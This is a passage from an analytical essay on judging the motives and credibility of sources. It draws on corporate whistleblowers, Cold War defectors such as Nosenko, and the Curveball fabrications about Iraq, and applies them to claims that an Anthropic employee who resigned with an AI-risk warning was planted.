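Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who uses the name Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. Twitter fired him in January 2022. In July he sent a complaint to US regulators and the Justice Department, saying that far too many employees could reach sensitive systems, that about half of Twitter's servers ran outdated software, and that executives had misled regulators about security. He supported the complaint with internal reports and correspondence. The *Washington Post* and CNN published the allegations in August.

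Twitter said it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his account inaccurate and his timing opportunistic. Elon Musk was then trying to get out of a $44 billion agreement to buy the company, and Zatko's complaint accused Twitter of misleading Musk about automated accounts. Zatko's lawyers, from the same nonprofit that had represented Haugen, said he had started preparing his disclosures before Musk became involved.

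Zatko's allegation about automated accounts was the most useful to Musk and one of the weakest. Twitter had published an estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of the accounts it counted as daily users who could see adverts were spam or fake, so evidence of many more bots elsewhere on the site didn't show that the estimate was false. Suspicion about Zatko's timing was a good reason to check this allegation closely, but it had little bearing on whether Twitter's servers ran old software.

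Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the trial that might have tested Zatko's complaint never took place. In August 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia after he used his position to look up users' details. The conviction supported Zatko's general warning about insiders' access, but the employee had left years before Zatko arrived. No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the central security allegations.

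### Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's global policy until 2017. In her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she wrote that Facebook had developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China, had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt worthless, and had tolerated sexual harassment by a senior executive. She gave internal documents about China to US senators and testified before them that April.

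Meta said it had fired Wynn-Williams for poor performance and toxic behaviour, that its investigation had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded, and that opponents of Facebook had since paid her. Free Beacon's *Top Dem Operative Bill Burton Behind PR Campaign for Facebook Whistleblower* reports that Burton's firm handled her publicity, as it had Haugen's. A shared publicist might explain why both women received so much attention, but not the events Wynn-Williams described, because she had left Facebook two years before Haugen joined.

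Earlier reporting supports parts of her account. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that Facebook had built a tool to suppress posts in China, and in 2017 an Australian newspaper obtained a document in which the company told advertisers it could identify when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. Meta says its former interest in China was no secret and that it eventually abandoned the plans. For many private conversations in the book, though, the main evidence is her memory.

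Soon after publication, an arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book because her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was accurate. A true statement can still be disparaging, so the order doesn't help readers decide whether to believe her.

### What documents change

When a company's internal papers become public, readers can check what they contain without trusting the person who leaked them, provided the papers are genuine. Facebook confirmed that two of the disputed slide sets were genuine by publishing them itself. The wording of the 2019 slide would be the same whether Haugen acted out of concern for children or dislike of Zuckerberg. The slide proves that Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse, but not that they were right.

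Her motive still matters because it can affect which documents she chose. Suppose a company has run 100 independent studies of a product. Each study has a 5 per cent chance of an alarming result if the product is harmless and a 60 per cent chance if it is harmful. If a listener sees one study picked at random and it is alarming, the likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. That would raise the estimated probability that the product is harmful from 10 per cent to 57 per cent.

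A hostile leaker would search for the worst study instead. Even if the product is harmless, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 studies is alarming. The leaker is almost as likely to find one at a harmless company as at a harmful one, so the listener's estimate should stay close to 10 per cent, even though the study is genuine. Forty alarming studies would be much stronger evidence, since a harmless product should have only about five.

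Other people besides Haugen also selected the evidence. Raychoudhury says Facebook's researchers highlighted the worst results because they were looking for problems to fix, and left out caveats their colleagues already knew. The *Journal* then chose what to quote, and Haugen thought it had published too little about countries where English isn't the main language.

Publishing more of the documents makes these choices easier to check. A journalist in the group that received Haugen's papers argued in Nieman Lab (2021) that the public should also be able to read them, with suitable redactions, and researchers at Harvard later put a searchable archive online. A company can also release what a leaker left out. It has a strong reason to do so if it holds 99 reassuring studies, though worries about privacy or lawsuits may stop it.

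Coxon released no documents, so his motive matters in judging more of what he said. But even a leaked memo predicting catastrophe would prove only that someone at the company expected one.

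## Walk-in defectors and the fear of planted agents

A leaked document removes the need to trust the leaker only if it is genuine, and intelligence services often can't be sure of that. A walk-in is someone who offers secrets to an intelligence service unasked. Some walk-ins are dangles, false volunteers sent by a hostile service to deceive or expose whoever accepts them. David Sacks raised much the same suspicion about Coxon when he suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Intelligence services have decades of practice telling real volunteers from false ones, and they have still made serious mistakes, both by trusting false volunteers and by turning away real ones.

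### What a dangle is for

When officers meet a dangle, a volunteer planted by their opponents, those opponents learn who the officers are, where they hold meetings and what equipment they issue. The officers' questions also reveal what they don't know. Once they trust the volunteer, he can feed them false information, waste their time or lead them into an ambush. To win that trust he has to bring some real secrets, so the officer who directs him must decide how much to give away.

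In 1988 Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the head of the CIA's Moscow station on a night train to Leningrad and offered to spy. The CIA had lost most of its Soviet agents since 1985 and didn't know why. Zhomov supplied documents suggesting that the KGB had caught them through skilful surveillance. In fact Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had sold their names to Moscow. The agency prepared an escape for Zhomov in 1990, but he never turned up, and by then the KGB had learned something about how the CIA smuggled people out of the country.

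An intelligence service could avoid planted agents by refusing every volunteer, but many of the CIA's most valuable Soviet agents were volunteers. This was partly because CIA officers in Moscow were watched so closely that they could hardly approach anyone themselves.

### Genuine volunteers turned away

On 12 August 1960 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, stopped two American students on a bridge in Moscow and asked them to take a letter to the US embassy. The CIA feared a Soviet trap, and the inexperienced officer it sent to Moscow failed to make contact. Penkovsky tried again through British and Canadian businessmen. American and British officers met him in a London hotel in April 1961, eight months after his first attempt. He then photographed thousands of pages of secret documents, including a manual for a type of missile that the Soviet Union placed in Cuba in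 1962. The manual helped analysts work out how soon the missiles there would be ready to fire. The KGB arrested him during the Cuban missile crisis, so the delay had used up a good part of the time in which he could have spied for the West.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar for Soviet fighter aircraft, approached the CIA's Moscow station chief at a petrol station in January 1977 and left a note in the chief's car. Headquarters told the chief not to respond. The KGB had staged approaches like this to catch and expel American officers, and Washington didn't want an incident just before the new secretary of state visited Moscow. Tolkachev kept trying for more than a year, adding technical details to his notes, before the CIA contacted him in early 1978. The US Air Force later estimated that his documents had saved it about $2 billion in research.

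Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, had spent 12 years secretly copying files by hand. In 1992 he carried samples to Latvia, where by most accounts CIA officers at the US embassy turned him away. He had no original documents, and anyone could have invented his notes. Diplomats at the British embassy listened to him, and that November MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, brought him to Britain with his family and the rest of his archive. The notes gave investigators leads to follow and helped the FBI build a case against Robert Lipka, a former clerk at the National Security Agency, who pleaded guilty to espionage in 1997. Because the British shared the archive, the CIA's mistake did much less harm than it might have.

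### False agents whom the CIA believed

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the Americans in Vienna. He told them that nearly all the Cubans the CIA thought were spying for it were working for Havana. Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst who later interviewed him, put the number at about four dozen over more than two decades. Not all of them had volunteered, and some had passed polygraph tests. Cuban television soon showed secretly filmed footage of CIA officers at work. Aspillaga was himself a walk-in, so a policy of refusing all volunteers would have protected the false agents.

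Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who wrote for extremist websites. Jordanian intelligence arrested him and, believing it had persuaded him to change sides, sent him to Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda's leaders. He sent back convincing material, including a video of himself with a senior member, and then claimed to have treated Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command. On 30 December 2009 he rode into a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. Nobody searched him at the gate, and he detonated a bomb that killed seven Americans working for the CIA, a Jordanian officer and an Afghan driver.

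Balawi was a supposed recruit, not a walk-in, but the CIA had to judge his loyalty as it would a walk-in's. Weeks before the bombing, a Jordanian officer warned a CIA colleague that Balawi might be leading them into a trap, but the warning never reached the people at the base. If it had, they could have protected themselves by searching him at the gate, without deciding whether he was loyal.

### Weighing the two mistakes

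Suppose 100 people volunteer to spy for an intelligence service and 30 of them are planted agents. The service gains 10 points for each genuine volunteer it accepts and loses 30 for each planted agent. Accepting everyone would gain 700 points and lose 900, so the service would do better to refuse everyone. It should accept an individual only if he is more than 75 per cent likely to be genuine.

Now suppose the service takes precautions. It meets volunteers away from its bases, searches them and tells them nothing about other agents, which reduces the loss from each dangle to 5 points. Accepting everyone then gains 700 points and loses 150, and a volunteer is worth accepting if the chance that he is genuine is above 33 per cent. The service can listen to many more people without having learned anything new about their motives.

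The numbers are invented, and a real service would struggle to estimate them because it rarely learns what a rejected volunteer would have told it. Penkovsky, Tolkachev and Mitrokhin are famous because they persisted. A genuine volunteer who gave up after one refusal would have left no record of what he knew, while a bombing leads to an inquiry. Officers who judge by the mistakes they can see therefore tend to be too suspicious.

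### Yuri Nosenko

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB major, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He said that the KGB had an agent inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit him, a prediction that led to a long argument within the CIA about a later volunteer. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, came to trust Golitsyn, whose warnings grew into a theory that Moscow was running an enormous, coordinated deception of the West.

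Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contacted the Americans in Geneva in June 1962, six months after Golitsyn's defection. He said he had spent official money on a drinking spree and would sell information to replace it. Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer who met him, reported that Nosenko had proved he was genuine. Bagley came to doubt this after he went back to headquarters and read Golitsyn's file, because Nosenko's information overlapped with Golitsyn's in some places and would have led the CIA away from it in others.

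Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964, two months after Lee Harvey Oswald assassinated President Kennedy, and said he wanted to defect. Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union from 1959 to 1962. Nosenko claimed to have handled the KGB's file on Oswald and said the KGB had thought Oswald unstable and never used him. The Soviet government would have wanted the Americans to believe this whether or not it was true. Nosenko also said the KGB had ordered him home by telegram, and the CIA took him to the United States in February.

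In April 1964 CIA officers gave Nosenko a polygraph test, told him he had failed and locked him up. They kept him first in an attic and then in a windowless concrete cell built for him at a training base. He had no lawyer and faced no charge, and he never confessed to being a plant. John Hart, a retired officer whom the agency brought back to review the case, told Congress in 1978 that the CIA had imprisoned Nosenko for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them.

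Nosenko admitted to some lies. He had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel but was a captain, and he had made up the telegram to hurry the Americans along. Bagley and his colleagues thought these lies exposed a KGB cover story. Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security questioned him again under better conditions and concluded in 1968 that he was genuine. The agency released him, compensated him and hired him as a consultant.

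Hart's study of the case, *The Monster Plot*, which the CIA declassified in 2019, cites numbered documents for many of its statements so that readers can trace them. The title refers to the theory of a vast Soviet deception, which Hart rejected. Some people still doubted Nosenko after he was cleared. A congressional committee decided in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald, but it didn't decide whether the KGB had sent him. In a 2007 book, Bagley still argued that Nosenko was a plant.

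### Heuer's five tests

In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, published in the CIA's journal in 1987, Richards Heuer examined how each side had reached its verdict. Heuer was a CIA officer who later became known for his work on the psychology of intelligence analysis. He had a personal stake in the dispute. *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in the same journal, reports that in 1975 he feared his position on Nosenko would stop him rising any further in operations. But his essay is mostly argument, so readers can assess his reasoning for themselves.

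An analyst using the motive test asks whether the other side had a reason to deceive. Nosenko's accusers suggested that the KGB wanted to discredit Golitsyn, protect an agent inside the CIA or hide its dealings with Oswald. Heuer thought this test was weak on its own, because a hostile service nearly always has some motive for deception and an imaginative analyst can usually find one. The KGB would have wanted to discredit Golitsyn even if Nosenko had been a real defector. The Oswald motive also can't explain Nosenko's first approach to the CIA, which came 17 months before Kennedy's assassination.

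An analyst can use motive to decide which deceptions are worth looking for, but needs other evidence to find out whether one is happening. That evidence has to be more likely if there is a deception than if there isn't.

Contradictions and gaps in a defector's story may show that it was invented. The KGB defector Yuri Nosenko's story had many, but defectors often inflate their rank, hide embarrassing episodes or forget dates, and years of hostile questioning in a second language produce more discrepancies. To know whether he had more than usual, analysts would have to compare him with defectors they were sure about. A careful intelligence service might also give a false defector a more consistent story than Nosenko's.

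In a **litmus test**, the analyst compares the new source with one whose reliability is already established. Nosenko's accusers used Golitsyn as that standard, so any disagreement between the two men counted against Nosenko. That was reasonable only if Golitsyn was right. As a genuine defector, he was a good witness to what he had seen at the KGB, but much of his theory was speculation about operations he hadn't seen. Later evidence from other sources favoured Nosenko. Mitrokhin's notes, which became public in 1999, describe KGB plans to track Nosenko down and kill him.

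One test compares how much a source's information harmed the other side with how much that side could have gained from a deception. Nosenko helped the Americans find microphones hidden in their Moscow embassy and gave a lead that pointed to John Vassall, a British naval clerk who was spying for the KGB. His accusers answered that Golitsyn had already put both secrets at risk, so Moscow lost little by giving them up.

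They also thought he had brought too little other information. A CIA memo of 25 March 1964 called his "positive intelligence", meaning information about Soviet plans and capabilities rather than spies, "practically nil", and treated this as a reason to doubt him even without other evidence. In a later memo, published by the declassified-documents website The Black Vault, another CIA writer called those statements incorrect and said that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service with the experience to judge Nosenko's information. The officers who locked Nosenko up about ten days after the first memo were therefore relying on an assessment that specialists had not checked.

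An analyst can test a source by predicting what should happen if the source is false, then waiting to see if it does. If Nosenko had come to protect a KGB agent high in the CIA, investigators might eventually have found that agent. Angleton's staff searched for years, damaging the careers of several loyal officers, and never found one. The search could have proved the accusers right, but its failure can't rule out an agent who hid well.

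Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine, but he didn't think suspicion of deception was foolish in itself. He thought analysts should use several tests together because any one of them could mislead. In a later book he pointed out that a well-run deception leaves little evidence in plain view, so an analyst who sees none should search systematically before ruling it out.

### Theories that absorb contrary evidence

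Nosenko's accusers had trouble using these tests fairly because their theory could explain any result. If Nosenko contradicted Golitsyn, they could say he was trying to discredit Golitsyn, as Golitsyn had predicted. If he confirmed something Golitsyn had said, they could say the KGB was giving away secrets it had already lost in order to make Nosenko believable. When other Soviet sources vouched for Nosenko, Angleton's staff suspected them too.

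Under the rules of probability, contradicting Golitsyn and agreeing with him cannot both be evidence that Nosenko is a plant. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is one. She expects a plant to contradict Golitsyn 80 per cent of the time and a genuine defector to do so 40 per cent of the time. If Nosenko contradicts Golitsyn, she should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. If he agrees, she should lower it to 25 per cent, because a genuine defector is three times as likely to agree (60 per cent against 20). If she would raise her estimate in both cases, she should have started with a higher one, and nothing Nosenko said is affecting her view.

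A clever plant might agree and disagree exactly as often as a genuine defector would. In that case, neither his agreements nor his disagreements are evidence of which he is, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. She needs some other kind of evidence, such as a message from his controller.

A theory like this can implicate the people who believe it. Clare Edward Petty, who worked on Angleton's own staff, saw how much the search for Soviet agents had harmed the CIA's work and concluded in the 1970s that Angleton himself might be one. In 2022 the historian John Newman argued that the real Soviet agent was Solie, the officer who had cleared Nosenko. If Solie was a traitor, his clearance of Nosenko is worthless, but using that clearance to prove he was a traitor would be circular.

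The theory also did practical harm. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer who had offered to work for the CIA, supported Nosenko's account, and Angleton's staff decided that he was another plant. South Africa arrested Loginov in 1967, and two years later he was sent back to the Soviet bloc against his will in a prisoner exchange.

### The suggestion that Coxon was planted

Sacks discussed Coxon on the *All-In* podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French blog post, translates what appears to be that discussion, without naming the speakers. One speaker calls the resignation an orchestrated operation, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s early story and how quickly AI-risk campaigners shared the thread. Coxon had asked to appear on the programme but cancelled that morning, so the hosts could not ask him who had put him in touch with the newspaper.

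Alexander Muse, who writes the newsletter Amuse on X and defends Sacks, says Sacks made a more serious suggestion, that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Muse calls this "the most aggressive thing Sacks said" and doesn't rely on it. He concedes that Coxon's fellowship at Newspeak House and scholarship from Good Ventures are consistent with Coxon's having such a plan or not.

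These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon had help publicising his resignation | The *Journal* knew in advance, and a communications firm reportedly worked with him | Messages between Coxon, the firm and the newspaper |
| Somebody persuaded him to resign | He says he decided alone and then asked for advice | Messages from the weeks before he left |
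| He joined Anthropic in order to leave it | His background, which fits either story | Messages or payments from before he was hired |

Muse asks for the communications that connected Coxon with the *Journal*'s reporter, and for a calendar showing why three campaigners were online when he posted. These records would show how he launched the thread, but they would show what he intended when he joined Anthropic only if they went back to the spring. Even if they showed that he planned his resignation carefully, people who do so often took the job in good faith.

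Coxon told Fox News that he had worked with no third parties, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The question, as reproduced by Townhall, was about "this whistleblowing and coming out", so if his answer was false, he may only have been hiding a publicist. A false answer therefore wouldn't be much evidence that somebody sent him to Anthropic months earlier. His denial is only weak evidence in his favour, since a planted employee would deny it too.

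His background might be weak evidence that he was planted. Suppose 90 per cent of planted employees would have ties to the AI-risk movement, compared with 30 per cent of other researchers who resign with a warning. Having such ties would then triple the odds that he was a plant. A listener who thought beforehand that one such resignation in 100 came from a plant would raise the probability to about 3 per cent. The starting figure is a guess, but to end up nearly certain, the listener would have to start out nearly certain or find much stronger evidence.

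### How far the comparison holds

A dangle has a controller who gains if the other side believes the agent. The KGB gained when the CIA stopped looking for a traitor, and Havana gained when the CIA paid and trained Cuban agents. Coxon's critics have several possible controllers in mind but no evidence that any of them directed him. Jaan Tallinn has funded AI-risk groups that shared the thread, but he also invested in Anthropic, so a warning that damaged the company could cost him money. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence five days before the resignation and cited Coxon the morning after it. According to Muse, Sacks said he doesn't think Sanders planned any of this. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports Sacks's broader claim that political actors have an incentive to amplify fear of AI during an election season. They do,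 but they would have the same incentive if Coxon had acted alone, which is Heuer's objection to reasoning from motive.

It is also unclear why anyone would have needed to plant him. Muse agrees with Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the podcast's hosts, that a large part of Anthropic's staff shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger, and that this is why the company didn't disown it. If so, a campaign group looking for a frightened insider could have approached one who already worked there instead of placing someone in the company and waiting.

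Intelligence services can give a volunteer work and check the results. In 1943 Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German foreign ministry, brought copies of diplomatic telegrams to Switzerland. The British turned him away as a probable plant, but the Americans accepted him. British codebreakers compared some of his telegrams with messages they had intercepted, and the texts matched. A service can also ask for a document it already has and check whether the volunteer delivers the same version.

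Some of what Coxon reported can be checked in a similar way. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) quotes him as saying that engineers at Anthropic soberly discuss whether next year's AI could produce a virus that kills everyone. Investigators could check whether those conversations took place. If they did, his report of them is true even if someone planted him to make it, since dangles carry a good deal of true information.

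His forecast offers much less to check. He told NBC that he was extrapolating about a year ahead, that some people think six months is plausible and that it might take two or three years. He also said the public should watch for whether AI can make itself smarter without human help. If that happens, his forecast will look better, but it won't show whether someone sent him, since a planted employee could also have made a correct forecast. A volunteer can also mislead people without being sent by anyone, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

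A dangle does much of his damage by meeting intelligence officers, because he sees their faces and learns their methods. People who read Coxon's thread avoid this risk, since they reveal nothing to him or to anyone who might have sent him. A false warning could still harm them by leading to bad policy, but governments can investigate a warning before acting on it, much as the guards at Khost could have searched Balawi before letting him in.

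The podcast discussion shows how easily the theory that Coxon was planted could become as hard to test as the case against Nosenko. One speaker finds it suspicious that the account had almost no earlier posts, and adds that if there were any, someone erased them. On that view, either an absence of old posts or traces of deleted ones would support the theory. Another passage treats Anthropic's failure to disown Coxon as a sign that something is wrong, because companies normally dispute what a whistleblower says. But if Anthropic had attacked him, critics could have called that normal for a company with something to hide, and few would have taken it as evidence that he was genuine. Anyone who thinks Coxon was planted could avoid this problem by saying now which records would change their mind.

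## Curveball and the failure to ask what a source wanted

The CIA officers who locked up Yuri Nosenko were too suspicious of a volunteer. American intelligence made the opposite mistake with Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker who told German officials that Saddam Hussein's government was making biological weapons in trucks. There were no such trucks, but in February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the story to the United Nations as part of the case for invading Iraq. Al-Janabi had a reason to tell an impressive story because he needed permission to stay in Germany, but the Americans hardly considered this when they judged his reports.

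### The asylum claim and the story

Al-Janabi reached Germany in November 1999. The historian Prados writes in *The Record on Curveball* (2007) that he came to Munich from North Africa and asked for political asylum. Al-Janabi later told an American interviewer that he had come by train from Belgium, hoping a smuggler would take him to Britain, and that the police found him without papers. He ended up in a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him. The Americans knew him by the code name Curveball.

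Curveball had worked briefly at Djerf al-Naddaf, a seed purification plant outside Baghdad. According to CBS News' *Iraqi defector "Curve Ball" speaks out* (2011), he told the BND that he had become a director there in 1995. He said trucks drove into one end of a warehouse, connected to hoses and pumps, and brewed biological agents, which smaller vehicles took out through hidden doors at the other end. He also said an accident in 1998 had killed 12 technicians. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, records that he reported seven mobile units at six sites, three of them already in production.

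### From the BND to the Security Council

President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, often called the Robb-Silberman commission after its chairmen, in 2004 to find out why the intelligence on Iraq had been wrong. Its March 2005 report gives a detailed account of who knew what about Curveball.

The BND passed summaries of its interviews with Curveball to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying he would refuse to speak to them. DIA officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought the analysts who read the reports should decide whether he was credible. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. Nobody at the DIA tried to find out whether he had held the job he claimed.

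The agencies' statements nevertheless became more confident. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, had told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies jointly judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

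The estimate cited several sources for the mobile units, but three of them had supplied only one report each. The DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. He appears to be Muhammad Harith, a former Iraqi intelligence officer. According to the BBC's *Iraq* (2013), Harith apparently made up his story because he wanted a new home.

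Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war:

| When | Who raised the doubt | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US Defense Department official who met him once | He had a hangover, and he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | The official told colleagues informally, and supervisors received an email on 4 February 2003 |
| 2001 | Two foreign intelligence services | Satellite images showed a wall across the trucks' supposed route | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
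| April 2002 | MI6 | He behaved like a fabricator, though much of his reporting was probably true | CIA analysts and MI6 both continued to rely on him |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative, over lunch with a CIA division chief | He was "crazy" and might be a fabricator | The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" |
| December 2002 | A CIA group chief | He had been more helpful when he needed resettlement | She lost the argument to a weapons analyst |

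The division chief was Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations. He says he warned Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, before Powell's speech, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and it isn't on his calendar. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, which Tenet denies. All three men had an interest in which account people believed. But two other officials remembered Drumheller telling them that he had spoken to McLaughlin, which makes that part of his account more believable.

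The WMD Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed any of these doubts to Powell. On 5 February 2003 he told the Security Council that the source was "an eyewitness" who had been present while the units produced biological agents.

### How the story fell apart

After the invasion, analysts went to Iraq to look for the people Curveball had named. The supposed designers of the trucks had never heard of him. His supervisors said the plant had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records showed he had been abroad during the accident he said he had witnessed. Two captured trailers that the CIA had presented as mobile weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

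The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He couldn't explain how trucks had driven past a six-foot wall, and the agency formally withdrew his reports that May. It suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum, and it found no evidence that an exile group or anyone else had directed him.

In 2011 al-Janabi admitted on camera to CBS News that he had invented the weapons to bring down Saddam. He said he had spent only four months at the plant and had left in 1994. Drumheller thought al-Janabi might have come to believe that this was his motive, but that he had really lied to stay in Germany. The political motive was also the more flattering one by then, and al-Janabi had run for the Iraqi parliament in 2010. Either motive would have given him a reason to exaggerate, so American analysts didn't need to know which was real before deciding to check his story.

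### What asking about motive would have achieved

Curveball's wish for asylum was only weak evidence that he was lying, because people who flee a dictatorship with true information usually want asylum too. Suppose 30 per cent of defectors who report on weapons are fabricators, and 95 per cent of the fabricators want asylum, compared with 90 per cent of the truthful defectors. Learning that a defector wants asylum should raise the estimated chance that he is lying only from 30 to about 31 per cent.

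The CIA group chief had noticed that Curveball became less helpful once he no longer needed the Germans' help, which was more useful evidence. She also thought his reports had improved suspiciously over time. But a truthful refugee might also tire of interviews once he felt safe. If 80 per cent of fabricators and 50 per cent of truthful defectors become less helpful after resettlement, this change in Curveball raises the chance that he was a fabricator to about 41 per cent.

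The wall was much stronger evidence of fabrication. If 30 per cent of fabricators describe a route that satellite images show to be blocked, and only 3 per cent of truthful witnesses do, the same starting estimate rises to 81 per cent. All these figures are invented, but a contradiction about the site is more informative than a wish for asylum because truthful witnesses seldom make such mistakes about the site.

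Some of the checks that exposed him were possible only after the invasion, because nobody could have safely interviewed his old supervisors while Saddam was in power. But the satellite images were available in 2001. United Nations inspectors could also visit the plant, and on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech, they found the wall was permanent. The CIA asked the Germans for access to him in late 2002 and accepted their refusal. The WMD Commission thought the CIA's leaders should have pressed harder, even if that strained relations with the BND.

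Most of what analysts took as corroboration of his story would have looked the same if he had been lying. Buildings stood where he said they did, but the group chief argued that this showed only that he had been there. American contractors confirmed that his design for a mobile laboratory would work, but a chemical engineer could have invented a workable design.

Documents can also go unchecked when they fit what people expect. The CIA had reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, and in October 2002 it received the documents behind them, but it took months to examine them properly. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded immediately that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. Anyone with a calendar could have found that mistake without knowing who forged the documents or why.

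Asking what Curveball wanted would have helped mainly by making these checks seem urgent sooner. He had a reason to tell an impressive story, so somebody should have had the job of finding out whether he had really seen any of it.

### Why his listeners relaxed

Analysts had good reasons to expect hidden weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made more than 30,000. Inspectors left the country in 1998, so the agencies had little new information when Curveball appeared. Charles Duelfer, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, told CBS News that Curveball was "telling everyone exactly what they expected to hear".

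Several sources told American officers before the war that Iraq had kept no banned weapons, but because of the same expectation the officers tended to dismiss this as "disinformation". The CIA even told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches by inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Confidence in the trucks also influenced judgements about chemical weapons. A senior analyst in that field said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme until Curveball's reports changed their minds.

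In January 2003 an MI6 officer met Tahir Jalil Habbush, the head of Iraqi intelligence, in Jordan. Habbush said that Iraq had no active programme for making weapons of mass destruction. He was right, but the BBC reports that MI6 discounted his statement as a deception by Saddam. The suspicion was reasonable, because Habbush would have wanted to prevent an invasion whether or not the weapons existed. The mistake was to examine his motive while paying little attention to Curveball's.

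Curveball had named the Iraqi scientist Basil al-Sa'ati as head of the secret weapons programme. Al-Sa'ati says that when he told American agents no such programme existed, they offered him $50,000 to encourage him to tell the truth. The offer gave him an incentive to confirm Curveball's story, but he refused it, though he may also have feared the consequences of admitting to a weapons programme.

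### Whose motives get examined

The Curveball case suggests that people are generally more likely to investigate a speaker's motives when they have something to lose by believing the speaker. This selectiveness can leave them with a distorted picture even if every investigation is honest and reaches the right answer.

Suppose 20 sources report on a weapons programme. Ten say it exists, ten say it doesn't, and four in each group are lying. An intelligence service that investigates all 20 and rejects the liars keeps six sources on each side. If it investigates only the ten who deny the programme, it is left with ten sources who say the programme exists and six who say it doesn't. It has rejected only liars, but the programme now looks more likely than it should.

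The same thing can happen with AI warnings. An investor who would lose money from a slowdown has a reason to find out who paid for Coxon's scholarship, while a campaigner for regulation would rather find out who pays influencers to mock "doomers". Both may discover something true, but the experiments on how opponents explain each other's behaviour suggest that they will also interpret their findings differently. A listener can test for this by imagining that Coxon, with the same friends and scholarship, had resigned to say that fears of AI were exaggerated. If his critics would not have looked into his past then, they should be equally curious about people on their own side.

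A listener's bias doesn't make their suspicion of a source wrong. People who found it convenient to doubt Habbush could still point out that he worked for Saddam, just as Coxon's critics can point to his publicist. Dismissing their evidence because they wanted to find it would be the genetic fallacy again.

### Poor handling or bias

Someone might object that the agencies' poor handling of Curveball is enough to explain their failure, whatever anyone's interests were. The DIA didn't check who he was, the Germans kept him away from the Americans, and a flawed procedure left a fabricator's report in circulation. Warnings also became milder as they moved up the CIA. Better procedures might have stopped the story before it reached Powell.

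The WMD Commission accepted all of this but thought that strong assumptions about Iraq were the main cause. Information about the wall reached the relevant analysts, and they explained it away, which supports the Commission's view. Carelessness alone should also have produced mistakes in both directions, but nearly all the known mistakes made Iraq look more dangerous. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigators were trying to explain why the agencies had overestimated Iraq and had less reason to look for mistakes that made it look less dangerous.

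Assumptions aren't the same as interests, though. An analyst with no wish for war could have expected hidden weapons because Iraq had hidden them before. There is stronger evidence that interests mattered after the invasion, when the old assumptions were proving wrong. Analysts told the commission that CIA managers were slow to give up on Curveball because they worried about how it would look. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that analysts who said the agency should admit it had been duped had to leave their jobs. The CIA's inspector general gave less damaging reasons for the delay, including that managers wanted to wait until the search in Iraq was over.

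Even before the war, analysts had a professional stake in Curveball. Prados points out that the CIA's weapons analysts had already used Curveball's reports in the October estimate when the group chief challenged them. The operations officers who doubted him worked for the same agency and government but had not based their own conclusions on his story. This difference might explain why the two groups disagreed, while loyalty to the Bush administration can't easily explain it.

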